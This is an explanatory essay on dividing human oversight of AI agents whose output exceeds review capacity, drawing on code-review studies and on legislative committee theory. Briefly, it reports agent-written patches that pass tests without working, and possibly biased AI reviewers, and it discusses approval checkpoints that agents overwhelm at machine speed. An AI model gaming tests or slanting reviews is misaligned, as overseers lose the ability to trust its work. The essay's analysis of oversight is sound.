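# Dividing oversight when an AI system produces more than its reviewers can read

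## What happens when an AI system writes more than its reviewers can read?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check what the system does or produces and keep the power to accept, reject or correct it. Regulators increasingly require such oversight, as the European Union's AI Act does in mandating meaningful human control over high-risk systems. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) object that such rules assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it involves in practice.

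The assumption becomes less reliable as output grows. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a software tool and observes the result. Agents can write code, research and reports at any hour, and some organizations now receive more of this work than the people responsible for it can read.

The *overseer* is the person or body that must finally accept, reject or correct the output, such as a head of engineering or a journal editor. A *specialist reviewer* is a human or an AI that checks one part or aspect of the output, such as its security, and reports to the overseer. *Review capacity* is the amount of output that reviewers can check to a stated standard in a given time. *Coverage* is the share of the output that they check to that standard. The last two definitions include a standard because reviewers could otherwise increase both measures by checking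 each item less carefully.

Most of the evidence comes from software, where people review one *code change* at a time. A code change, which many companies call a pull request, is a set of edits submitted for approval. A developer or an agent makes the edits in a copy of the program and submits them. Automated tests run, and then a colleague compares the new lines with the old ones, tries to work out how they affect the rest of the program, and approves them or asks for revisions. Approved edits go into the shared code and reach users in a later release. If a fault turns up, the team can undo, or *revert*, the change.

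### The arithmetic of a full queue

Suppose a company's agents submit 400 changes a day and a proper check of each change takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours, but the company has only five reviewers who can each read for four hours a day, for a total of 20 hours.

The reviewers can check 80 changes a day properly and leave 320 unread, which gives 20% coverage. Or they can spend three minutes on each change and approve all 400, but coverage is then zero by the 15-minute standard. If the company requires a proper check of every change and lets the rest wait, the backlog grows by 320 changes a day. After a five-day week it reaches 1,600, which would take the whole team twenty working days to read, while new changes keep coming in.

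These numbers are invented but plausible. A practitioner's blog post, Cate's *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (2026), describes a group of agents that produces about two changes an hour, weekends included, or around 50 a day. Eight such groups would produce the 400. The four reading hours are probably generous. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites earlier studies in which open-source developers reported 6.4 hours of reviewing a week and developers at Google 3.2. At the Google rate, the five reviewers would have 16 hours a week for 500 hours of reading, enough to cover about 3% of it.

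Reading time is only one of the resources that can run short. A company that lacks it can add reviewers, ask for smaller changes or have machines do some of the reading.

Adding reviewers does not fix a lack of expertise if the new reviewers don't have that expertise either. Suppose 40 of the 400 changes touch the code that encrypts payments, and only one of the five reviewers understands encryption. Those 40 changes need ten hours of review, but that reviewer has four hours a day, enough for 16 of them. Hiring five more generalists would not help with the remaining 24. Hiring another person who knows encryption would help, as would a rule that sends the current expert only encryption changes.

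Reviewers can also miss how the parts fit together. Suppose one change makes a program record waiting times in milliseconds, and another, which a different reviewer reads, adds a calculation written for seconds. Each change is fine by itself, but together they produce a result that is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Reading either one for longer probably wouldn't reveal the fault, because it comes from combining them. A team can't check every combination either, since 400 changes make 79,800 pairs. The remedy is somebody whose job is to know the whole system, or tests that run the parts together.

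### What firms did with the extra code

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton studied what happens inside companies after they start using AI agents. They used records of code submissions, task lists, calendars and AI tool use from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams.

Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted agents at different dates. To estimate the agents' effect on a quantity such as review time, they measure how much it changed at each adopter from before adoption to after, then subtract the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or never did. The estimate is sound only if, without agents, the quantity would have changed by the same amount in both groups. They argue that it would have, because the adoption date depends heavily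 on security approval, legal approval and pilot projects, and the length of those steps plausibly has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, agents led to 30% more lines of code and 23% more code changes. But the estimated rise in completed tasks was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

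A November 14 revision extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes its estimates as 44% more lines of code, 35.7% more code changes, and 13.7% more completed tasks, though the increase in tasks is only borderline significant. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. The two versions differ in the firms and months they cover, so the larger estimates in November are weak evidence that the effects are growing.

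Woodruff had written earlier the same week that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it without a real check. Chen and Stratton's paper changed his mind. They estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%, almost exactly matching the growth in lines of code. Bug reports per developer showed no significant change. On these figures, the typical firm in the sample kept reading the code, and its work was delayed as a result. The firms also relied on a narrow pool of reviewers, since people who already knew the code in question did 82.8% of the reviews. That looks like a shortage of expertise as much as of hours, because a new hire can start reading immediately but needs time to become familiar with the code.

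The study measures the effect of a firm adopting agents, so its results combine heavy users with colleagues who never used them. Because the data are event logs, reviews that last 58% longer may involve more reading or just longer gaps between sittings, although the extra comments suggest more reading. Woodruff also cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports is a poor measure of serious failures, on which the paper has no data. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed did describe outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required a senior colleague to approve all such code.

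*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, reports an even larger gap between writing code and releasing it. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved edits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks in the process, without singling out review.

Reviewers do not always maintain their scrutiny when output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines one company that ordered its developers to double their output. Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many changes, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. This resembles the three-minute option, though a silent approval can also follow a careful reading. The outcome probably differed from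 that at Chen and Stratton's firms because this company measured success by the number of approved changes that went into the shared code, so changes still waiting for review did not count. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. Perhaps automated review caught the faults that humans no longer looked for, or human review had never caught many of them. The data would also look the same if there were more faults that nobody had noticed yet.

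AI may not be the cause when reviews get lighter. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after their projects started using AI agents and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups.

Open-source AI research projects give a more direct measure of coverage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures the share of code changes that received at least one formal review from a human other than the author. For changes with no sign of AI use, the share stayed near 80% from early 2024 onward. For AI-assisted changes, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls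 fleet operators, the share fell from roughly 50% to under 30%, or to 40% when counting only projects that stayed active throughout. These shares are upper limits on coverage in the strict sense, because a three-minute approval counts as a review.

### How developers oversee agents day to day

Reviewing finished output is only part of oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use agents professionally, most of them daily, and found four kinds of oversight. Two take place before there is anything to review. The developer configures the agent before giving it any task (*a priori control*) and works out a plan with it before it carries out the plan (*co-planning*). The other two are watching the agent work and stepping in (*real-time monitoring*) and checking the result (*post hoc review*).

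Vella and Blincoe (2026) report similar findings in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, based on questionnaires that 158 professional engineers answered at the start and 95 of them answered again six months later. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. If the five reviewers in the arithmetic above also direct the agents, they have less than the four hours for reading. Directing may save as much time as it takes if better instructions lead to changes that take less than 15 minutes to check, but neither study measures this.

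The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found agent-written code hard to review and used shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests are easy to run repeatedly, but earlier research that Dhanorkar and colleagues cite documents patches that pass their tests and still do not work. The researchers conclude that the developers wanted "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Twelve of the 17 developers work for the same company as the researchers, who sought out heavy users at well-resourced organizations, so the findings do not show how common each practice is elsewhere. The researchers expect less experienced users to have a harder time.

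### When the queue does not wait

Unlike a code change, many agent actions do not wait for a reviewer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect where several agents interact. The software around an agent can include approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person agrees. This works with one slow agent. But when agents pass work to one another, a single task can set off many further actions, and approval requests arrive at machine speed. Once there are more requests than reviewers can handle, another checkpoint adds no oversight and either lengthens the queue or shortens the time spent on each request.

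When agents interact, it also becomes less likely that anyone sees the whole system. Reid and colleagues warn that messages between agents can drift beyond what humans can follow, and that when the agents belong to different organizations, some failures are beyond any single organization's controls. An overseer could miss such a failure even with ample time to read.

Software is probably the easy case. Reid and colleagues describe it as something of an exception, because programs can check much of the output automatically and errors surface quickly. Verifying legal work takes a qualified practitioner's judgment. A long-range plan has no correct answer to check it against, and early mistakes compound. Their point is about where agents perform well, but it also applies to review. A ministry or law firm that received AI-written documents at the rate in the example would have fewer easy checks,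 and the 15 minutes would seem too short.

An overseer with 20 hours for 100 hours of reading has three ways to respond. It can check selectively, giving 80 changes 15 minutes each, but the result then depends heavily on how it chooses them. It can limit what arrives, either by holding the agents to about 80 changes a day or by accepting only changes that a reviewer can properly check in three minutes. Or it can divide the checking among specialists, who can check more in an hour because they already know the material. Dividing the work adds no hours by itself, and the overseer must rely on reports about work it has not read. Legislative committees are the oldest large-scale example of this arrangement.

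## How do legislatures rely on committees for bills most members never read?

Members of the US Congress vote on far more legislation than they can study. In the 112th Congress (2011–2012), they introduced more than 12,000 bills. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) describes how little time members have for these. In 2013 the House Democrats' campaign organization gave new members a model daily schedule with four hours for phoning donors, one to two for meeting constituents and two for committee and floor proceedings, but none for reading other members' bills. Staff do most of that reading, and the House had 7,703 professional staff in 2015, down from 11,537 in 1985. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, 67% thought it important that members have adequate time and resources to understand legislation, and 6% were satisfied with how Congress was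 doing on this.

Congress divides the work among committees. A committee is a group of members who handle one subject, such as agriculture, and report on it to the whole chamber, which political scientists call the floor. In AI review, the committee corresponds to the specialist reviewer and the floor to the overseer. Political scientists were not writing about AI when they studied committees, so any lesson for AI review is an inference.

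### A bill's path through the House

*Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) describes how the House refers bills to committees. Suppose a member introduces a bill on crop insurance, which a lobbyist or the member's staff may have drafted. The Speaker, who leads the House, refers it to a committee based on its subject. In practice, officials called parliamentarians read the bill and recommend a committee, in this case the Agriculture Committee. Since 1974, the Speaker has been able to send one bill to several committees.

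The committee's chair then decides whether to take up the bill. Most bills die at this point, because a committee can kill a bill by ignoring it. If the chair takes up the bill, the committee may hold hearings, where members question officials, outside experts and interest groups. The committee then holds a *markup*, a meeting where members go through the text line by line or section by section and vote on changes. If a majority approves the result, the committee sends it to the floor, usually with a written report. The report explains each section, compares it with existing law, estimates the cost and records the committee's votes. It may also include objections from dissenting members.

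Only about 14% of bills reach the House floor. The House passes most minor bills under a shortcut that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. For a major bill, the Rules Committee, which the majority party's leaders control, proposes how long members may debate and which amendments they may offer. The House votes on whether to accept those terms, then debates the bill, votes on the amendments and votes on the whole bill. The Senate has its own committees and must also pass the bill. Leaders sometimes skip these steps and bring a huge package straight to the floor.

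Congress also gives members a reason to become experts. House rules let a member sit on no more than two standing committees, and by custom members keep their committee seats for as long as voters re-elect them. Rank depends on unbroken service on the committee, and the longest-serving members are next in line to be chair. Someone who might be chair of Agriculture in fifteen years has good reason to learn about crop insurance, and will rely on others when voting on most other subjects.

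### Voting on a colleague's word

A member who knows little about a bill may vote the way a trusted, better-informed person does, which political scientists call *cue-taking*. It is a form of deference, which means accepting a reviewer's conclusion without checking the reasons for it. John Kingdon, who studied how members of Congress decide, found that the cues include committee reports, memos from party leaders and the votes of colleagues.

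In 1975, Donald Matthews and James Stimson proposed that a member who faces a complex and unfamiliar vote looks for a colleague who knows more about it and with whom the member would probably agree after studying the matter. The agreement matters because an expert with different aims could lead the member to the wrong vote. They interviewed a random sample of 100 House members, nearly all of whom described taking cues from colleagues. Majority-party members said they followed the committee's chair, while minority-party members said they followed the ranking member, their party's senior person on the committee.

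Matthews and Stimson then wrote a computer program that predicted each member's votes from those of likely cue-givers. About 88% of its roughly 400,000 predictions for votes between 1965 and 1969 were right. That is impressive but doesn't prove that members followed cues, because like-minded members would often vote the same way even if neither paid attention to the other.

Christian Fong got around this problem in 2019. When a member dies, resigns or changes committee during a session, someone else takes the seat and starts to gain expertise, while presumably keeping much the same politics. Fong found that colleagues with ties to the new committee member became significantly more likely to cosponsor that member's bills (add their names in support), including across party lines. This is better evidence that expertise itself attracts followers.

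Members also take cues from outside Congress. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues studied 6,633 House bills that members promoted to one another in "Dear Colleague" letters between 1999 and 2010. They recorded which interest groups each letter named as supporters and measured each group's connections by the legal briefs it signed with other groups. With other characteristics held at typical values, a bill endorsed only by unconnected groups had a predicted 33 cosponsors. One endorsement from a group as well connected as Planned Parenthood raised the prediction to 51. The same increase would take 61 endorsements from groups no better connected than average.

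A prominent endorser no longer made a measurable difference once a bill reached a committee decision or a floor vote. The number of groups behind the bill and the number of cosponsors predicted whether it passed. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues explain that members have heard more arguments by then, and that a wrong vote does more political damage than cosponsoring the wrong bill, which a member can undo. So members seem to rely most on a single quick cue when they know least and can still change their minds. The study cannot rule out that prominent groups are good at picking bills that would have attracted support anyway.

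### Three accounts of why committees exist

An interest group that endorses a bill usually knows the subject and wants something from the bill. The same may be true of a committee, so how far other members should trust it depends partly on why the chamber has committees. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) summarize the main explanations in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*.

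In Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel's informational account, legislators don't know what a policy will do, so the chamber sets up committees to find out. A report is useful only if the chamber can believe it, so the account predicts that committees will mostly resemble the chamber or contain members with opposing views. The chamber should treat a committee's report as evidence, but give it less weight the further the committee's aims are from the chamber's.

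According to the distributive account, which Barry Weingast and William Marshall set out in 1988, members mainly want benefits for their own districts. A member from a farming district could trade votes with one from a city that wants better trains, but neither can be sure the other will keep the promise. The bargain lasts if each controls the committee that handles their issue. Committees should then fill up with the members who most want the benefits those committees hand out. Other members would be unwise to believe the Agriculture Committee when it asks for larger farm subsidies, although they may approve them anyway to protect their own side of the trade.

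Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in 1993 that committees serve the majority party, whose leaders use appointments to control the agenda and reward loyalty. If so, the majority can trust the loyal members who get the important seats to protect the party's interests, and the minority should discount what those members recommend. Majority and minority members told Matthews and Stimson that they followed different cues, which fits this account well.

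The evidence does not show which account is correct. Ambrus and colleagues cite research by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal in which most committees in most Congresses did not have unusual preferences, which supports the informational account. They also cite Tim Groseclose and David King, who checked these three accounts, and a fourth about rivalry between the House and Senate, against a list of facts about Congress. None of the four fits all the facts, and some facts fit several accounts. For example, a farmer who asks to join the Agriculture Committee knows about crops and probably likes subsidies.

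A committee can also have power even if other members don't believe what it tells them. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, attribute committee power to the rules on proposing, amending and especially vetoing bills. If they are right, the floor may pass a committee's bill because it has no better option, so passage is weak evidence that the floor trusted the committee's advice.

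### What a biased committee can credibly say

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much an uninformed person can learn from an expert who wants something different. Gilligan and Krehbiel built their theory of committees on this model.

Suppose the right size for the crop insurance program is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the committee knows θ. The floor's loss is the squared distance between the size it enacts and θ. The committee wants a program 0.1 larger than θ, so its loss is the squared distance between the enacted size and θ + 0.1. This gap of 0.1 is the *reviewer bias*, the difference between the outcomes the reviewer and the overseer prefer. Both sides know the bias. The committee sends a message, which the floor cannot check and which adds nothing to the committee's loss, and then the floor enacts whatever size it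 likes.

If the floor learns nothing, its best choice is 0.5, and its expected squared error is 1/12, or 0.083.

The committee can't credibly state the exact number. If the floor believed it, the committee would report θ + 0.1 and get the program it wants. A floor that expected this would subtract 0.1, the committee would respond by adding 0.2, and the numbers would soon mean nothing.

But a vaguer message can work. Let the committee say only whether θ is below or above some cut-off c. If it says "below", the floor enacts the middle of the lower range, c/2. If it says "above", the floor enacts the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For the committee to be honest on both sides of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two messages when θ is exactly c. It then wants a program of size c + 0.1, which must lie halfway between the floor's two responses:

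c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

Subtracting c/2 and 0.1 from both sides leaves c/2 = 0.15, so the cut-off is 0.3. The floor enacts 0.15 when it hears "below 0.3" and 0.65 when it hears "above 0.3".

The committee would not respect a cut-off of 0.5, although the floor would learn more if it did. The floor would enact 0.25 if the committee said "below" and 0.75 if it said "above". A committee that knew θ to be 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "above".

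Within a range of width w, the expected squared error is w²/12, and θ falls in that range with probability w. The total expected error across the two ranges is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no message from the committee it would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so a biased committee's choice between two messages removes more than 60% of the error.

The committee can't credibly give more detail at this bias. With three or more ranges, the same indifference condition makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which don't fit between 0 and 1. A larger bias also makes the two-way message less informative. The cut-off is 0.5 minus twice the bias, so a bias of 0.2 moves it down to 0.1 and raises the error to 0.061. At a bias of 0.25, the cut-off reaches 0 and no message from the committee is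 credible. The floor also learns more from the message that goes against the committee's interest, because a committee that likes large programs narrows θ to a small range when it admits that a small program will do.

These figures are for the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which the floor ignores the committee and the committee, knowing this, says nothing useful.

### Should the floor be able to amend?

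The floor could do better by letting the committee decide. A committee with full control would enact θ + 0.1 every time. The squared error would be 0.01, about a third of the error when the floor listens to the committee and then decides for itself. But this works only if the floor can't revise the program afterwards. If it could, it would subtract 0.1, and the committee would go back to exaggerating.

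Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision Making And Standing Committees*, study a case in which the floor gives up less control. Under an *open rule*, the floor may amend the committee's bill freely, as in the calculation above. Under a *closed rule*, it must accept the bill as written or keep the status quo. In their model, the committee must also make an effort to learn θ, and may choose not to.

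Suppose the status quo is 0.5, the size the floor would choose with no information. For a bias of 0.1, Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas then give an expected squared error of 0.015 under the closed rule, about half the 0.031 under the open rule. Under the closed rule, the committee usually gets the oversized program it wants, but its proposals reveal more about θ. It would also put more effort into learning θ, up to 0.088 in the same units as the squared error, compared with 0.053 under the open rule. If learning θ takes effort equal to 0.07, the committee won't learn it under the open rule, and the floor's expected error returns to its no-information level of 0.083.

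A larger bias makes the closed rule less attractive. By the same formulas, the floor does at least as well under a closed rule when the bias is no more than about 0.16, and at least as well under an open rule when it is above about 0.20. Between those values, the closed rule helps the floor only if the committee would not do the research under an open rule.

Hirsch and Shotts (2012), in *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power*, challenge the idea that closed rules encourage expertise. They point out that in the model the floor commits to a rule before the committee does its research, whereas Congress grants rules after the committee has written the bill. Their main objection is to the kind of information in the model. Once the floor learns θ, it can use it to design any program it likes. Some expertise does work this way. During the 2009 health care debate, senators on the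 Finance Committee worked out savings in Medicare payments that could have helped fund a liberal, moderate or conservative reform. But another Senate committee worked out how to design a public insurance plan, and that work was useful only to people who wanted one.

Hirsch and Shotts find that an open rule encourages more expertise when that expertise improves only one particular bill. Suppose the floor's ideal policy is at 0 and the committee wants something to the right of it. The committee writes a bill at 0.3 and improves it until its quality is worth 0.10 to everyone. With squared losses, the bill's position lowers the floor's payoff by 0.09, so the floor gains 0.01. Amending the bill back to 0 would lose both the quality and the gain, so the floor leaves it alone. The floor's right to amend forces the committee to do this work. Under a closed rule with a status quo at −0.4, which lowers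 the floor's payoff by 0.16, the committee could have passed a bill at 0.3 without improving its quality at all.

Hirsch and Shotts reverse the usual advice about whom to appoint to a committee. They show that the floor may want members with extreme preferences, because such members will work harder to get their way. In the signalling model, extreme preferences make the committee less believable. The results differ because everyone in Hirsch and Shotts's model can observe how good the bill is, so the floor doesn't have to take the committee's word for it.

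### Two committees that want opposite things

If one biased expert is hard to believe, the floor could consult two with opposite biases. Gilligan and Krehbiel modelled this in 1989. Both experts know θ, the right size for the program, but one wants it 0.1 larger and the other wants it 0.1 smaller. They report separately. The floor believes the reports if they agree, and otherwise ignores both and enacts 0.5.

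Because a disagreement between the experts leads to 0.5, they tell the truth unless θ is close to the middle. If θ is 0.2, the expert who likes large programs wants 0.3. Telling the truth produces 0.2, which is closer to 0.3 than 0.5 is. If θ is 0.35, that expert wants 0.45 and would rather cause a disagreement. When θ is between 0.3 and 0.7, the floor learns only that it is in that range. The floor's expected squared error under the open rule is 0.005, about a sixth of the error with one expert.

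Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, showed that the floor can get complete information under an open rule, but never under a closed rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel had assumed that the floor learns nothing from conflicting reports. Krishna and Morgan let the floor choose a different response to each pair of conflicting reports, so that neither expert can gain by misreporting.

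Krehbiel replied that this equilibrium is a less plausible account of how legislators signal to one another. He also argued that it doesn't fit the record, because Congress tends to use restrictive rules more often when a committee's members disagree among themselves, which is when Krishna and Morgan's open rule works perfectly. Theory can't settle which equilibrium people actually play, because both are consistent with rational behavior.

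### What happened in the laboratory

Battaglini and colleagues tested this with students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 320 of them in the main experiment. A computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it to the students playing experts. Each expert sent a number to a student playing the legislature, who then made the decision. Each expert's ideal decision was 10 or 20 away from the true number (a bias of 0.1 or 0.2). When there were two experts, their biases were always in opposite directions. Under the open rule, the legislature could pick any number. Under the closed rule, it had to choose between one expert's proposal and a status quo of 50. Each student played 30 rounds, with new groups every round, and earned money for three rounds chosen at random.

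The average squared errors appear below, next to the theoretical values. On this scale, always choosing 50 gives an error of 833.

| Arrangement | Predicted, bias 10 | Observed, bias 10 | Predicted, bias 20 | Observed, bias 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, open rule | 308 | 134 | 608 | 383 |
| Two experts, open rule | 53 (Gilligan and Krehbiel) or 0 (Krishna and Morgan) | 94 | 427 or 0 | 307 |
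| Two experts, closed rule | 73 or 13 | 131 | 187 or 107 | 368 |

Biased advice helped in every arrangement, but it helped less when the bias was larger. Under the open rule, error rose with bias, which supports Gilligan and Krehbiel, since bias makes no difference under that rule in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium. Under the closed rule, the legislature ended up with the proposing expert's favorite outcome in 60.5% of rounds at the low bias and 37% at the high bias. It got its own ideal outcome in about 3% and 2% of rounds, respectively.

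With one expert, the students did much better than the theory predicts. Experts revealed more than was in their interest, as is common in such experiments, and the legislatures used the extra information.

Adding a second expert reduced average errors less than either theory predicted, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Battaglini and colleagues attribute this to what they call the *confusion effect*. The two experts exaggerated in opposite directions in more than 95% of rounds. At the low bias, their ideal outcomes were 20 apart, but the numbers they sent were 48 apart on average. Given such conflicting advice, some legislatures ignored both experts and chose 50. They did this more often than legislatures with one expert, though the difference was significant only at the high bias. At each bias, the tests compared only four averages per arrangement, one for each session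 or separate pool of players. They could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so the results don't show that second opinions are useless.

How the second expert reports also seems to matter. In a variant of the closed rule where that expert gave a range instead of a single number, the error at the low bias fell to 75, significantly below the 134 with one expert. Battaglini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a two-dimensional decision, in which two experts produced better-informed decisions than one. In their own experiment, the students who played experts were given the true number, so it does not test whether a closed rule makes people do more research.

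### What happened in the House

Real legislators face higher stakes than students, but researchers can't see what legislators privately know. Ambrus, Sándor and You therefore looked for indirect evidence for the informational theory in 541 final votes in the House between 2001 and 2011.

Ambrus, Sándor and You tested a model from Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*. In the model, a lobbyist has the information, and the legislature picks both the committee that talks to the lobbyist and the rule for that committee's bill. If the lobbyist's bias is small, the legislature should choose a committee that shares it and grant a closed rule, which bars amendments. If the bias is large, the legislature should keep the right to amend. The researchers could not observe the lobbyists, so they used the bill's sponsor as a stand-in. They measured bias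 as the distance between political scores, which place members from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. They used the majority leader's score for the floor and the chair's score for the committee.

Sponsors with views close to the majority leader's did get closed rules more often. Over the range with most of the data, the estimated chance of a closed rule fell from above 90% to about 60% as the sponsor's distance from the leader increased. But this result loses statistical significance when the analysis accounts for differences between committees and Congresses, or when it uses the Speaker's score to represent the floor. Even in the main analysis, the sponsor's bias explains less than 4% of the variation in rules. Party leaders who simply protect bills they like would produce the same pattern.

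The result on committees held up better. Of 175 bills that went to several committees, 128 had as their lead committee the one whose chair was politically closest to the sponsor. With roughly three committees to choose from on average, chance alone would produce this in about a third of cases. Over the whole period, committees also tended to lean the same way as the sponsors whose bills they usually handled. The informational theory predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that people who specialize in a subject may develop the same leanings, as Ken Kollman suggested for the similar match between committees and lobbyists. Ambrus, Sándor and You conclude that information is only one of the factors.

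### What carries over to AI review

The link between bias and detail is the part of the model most likely to apply to AI review. It requires only a reviewer who knows more than the overseer, prefers a different outcome and chooses its report accordingly. A human reviewer whose team is waiting for a code change has a reason to prefer approval. If the model is a fair guide, the overseer learns more when that reviewer asks to hold the change back than when the reviewer approves it. Asking such a reviewer for a risk score out of 100 instead of a yes or no may add no information.

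An AI reviewer could be biased too, for instance if its developers trained it on the judgments of people who preferred to approve. But the bias might be fixed, with the reviewer not adjusting its reports to the overseer's likely reaction. An overseer who had measured the bias could then correct for it. The model also assumes that the reviewer knows the truth, so it doesn't cover a reviewer, human or AI, that honestly misses a fault.

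The debate over amendments also applies to AI review. An overseer that can't rewrite a large code change has to accept it or send it back, which is in effect a closed rule. Much of the work that goes into such a change improves only that change, as with the public insurance plan, so Hirsch and Shotts's result suggests that the overseer should keep a real ability to amend, provided it can see the quality of what it gets. It may well not be able to when nobody has time to read the output. The laboratory results suggest that an overseer that consults two reviewers with opposite leanings should decide beforehand what to do when they disagree, since it may otherwise ignore both.

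The political safeguards carry over less easily. Voters and party leaders can remove a committee member. A member who misleads colleagues about crop insurance must ask them for their votes next year, and interest groups are likely to complain if the bill harms them. An organization can stop using an AI reviewer, but that prospect may not affect how the AI reviews. Human specialists in a company are somewhere in between, because they are not elected but can lose their jobs or reputations.

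Members of Congress also know one another from years of speeches, votes and conversations. Both accounts depend on this history. In the model, the floor knows the committee's bias, and Matthews and Stimson's cue-takers pick people they expect to agree with. An AI reviewer may have no such history, and an update may change its leanings and make its earlier record a poor guide. However, an organization can test it on hundreds of cases with known answers before relying on it, which no legislature can do with a committee chair.

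## What do omnibus bills show about approving very large packages?

When the House votes on a crop insurance bill, members can ask someone on the Agriculture Committee about it. They have a harder time knowing whom to ask about a thousand-page bill that also covers airports, health care and the tax code. Congress now passes much of its important legislation in bills this broad.

An *omnibus bill* combines measures from several policy areas. It is a kind of *package*, a set of separate items that people must accept or reject as a whole. A large code change or plan from an AI agent is also a package if the overseer has to give one answer to all of it.

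*Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001) describes how party leaders build omnibus bills. They start with a core that most members support or think they have to pass, such as the annual budget, and attach other measures, including some that would probably fail alone. The core gets most of the attention, and members seldom know the details of the rest. When Senator Robert Byrd was asked in 1998 whether he knew what was in that year's omnibus spending bill, he replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." By the time the bill reaches the floor, members can usually only accept or reject all of it.

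Congress, for example, had repeatedly failed to renew an airport development program. Members disagreed about its direction, and nine committees had a claim to the subject. In 1982, Senators Robert Dole and Bob Packwood attached the renewal to a popular tax bill. The chair of the House aviation subcommittee was pleased, because a separate bill would have attracted contentious amendments. Packaging can also get a measure past a president who opposes it. Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish the Small Business Administration and promised to veto a bill that kept it going. Congress put the measure into a larger bill containing things Reagan wanted, and he signed it.

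### Which measures get attached

Some bills with "omnibus" in their title cover one narrow subject, so Krutz used a stricter definition. He started with 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, chosen mainly by how much coverage they got in *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress's work. He counted a bill as omnibus if it covered at least three of 19 broad policy areas or ten of 224 narrower ones, and if it was more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill.

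By this test, 242 of the major bills, about a fifth, were omnibus bills. The book's foreword also puts the peak in the 1980s at about a fifth, but Krutz's chart shows the share ranging from 15% to 30% in the later decades. Omnibus bills matter more than these counts suggest because they are large. They took up 39% of the almanac's coverage of major bills from 1981 to 1994, compared with about 15% before that.

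Over 98% of the omnibus bills became law, but members did not necessarily like everything in them. Leaders build these bills around a core that is almost certain to pass, which helps the attached measures pass too. Krutz traced 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders attached 511 of them (16%) to omnibus bills, and 98% of those 511 became law, compared with 28% of the rest.

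Krutz then estimated what makes a bill likely to be attached. If a bill would otherwise have a 50% chance, opposition in Congress raises it to about 80%, and opposition from the president raises it to about 89%. The chance also rises steeply if many committees share responsibility for the bill's subject. Health bills were the most common attachments, and about 22 committees shared responsibility for health policy. But if a bill is much more prominent than average, its chance falls from 50% to about 6%. These are the largest effects possible in the model, and they would be smaller for most bills.

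The attachments therefore tend to be measures that somebody objected to and few people were watching, rather than a random sample of legislation. A member who studies the core and finds it sound has learned very little about the rest.

### Late texts and friendly summaries

Leaders can make a long bill harder to check by releasing it late. Around 10:30 p.m. on February 12, 2009, negotiators from the House and Senate filed the final text of the economic stimulus bill, which ran to 1,100 pages and 175,000 words. The House began debating it 13 hours later and had passed it by 3 p.m. the next day.

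Curry (2011), in *Information Control*, calculates that reading the bill at 200 words a minute would have taken about 14.5 hours without a break. College students read at about that speed when they only need to pass a multiple-choice test. At 138 words a minute, which Curry cites as a possible pace for deeper understanding, it would have taken 21 hours. The 246 members who voted for the bill had seen an earlier version, but the text had grown by more than 60,000 words in less than two weeks.

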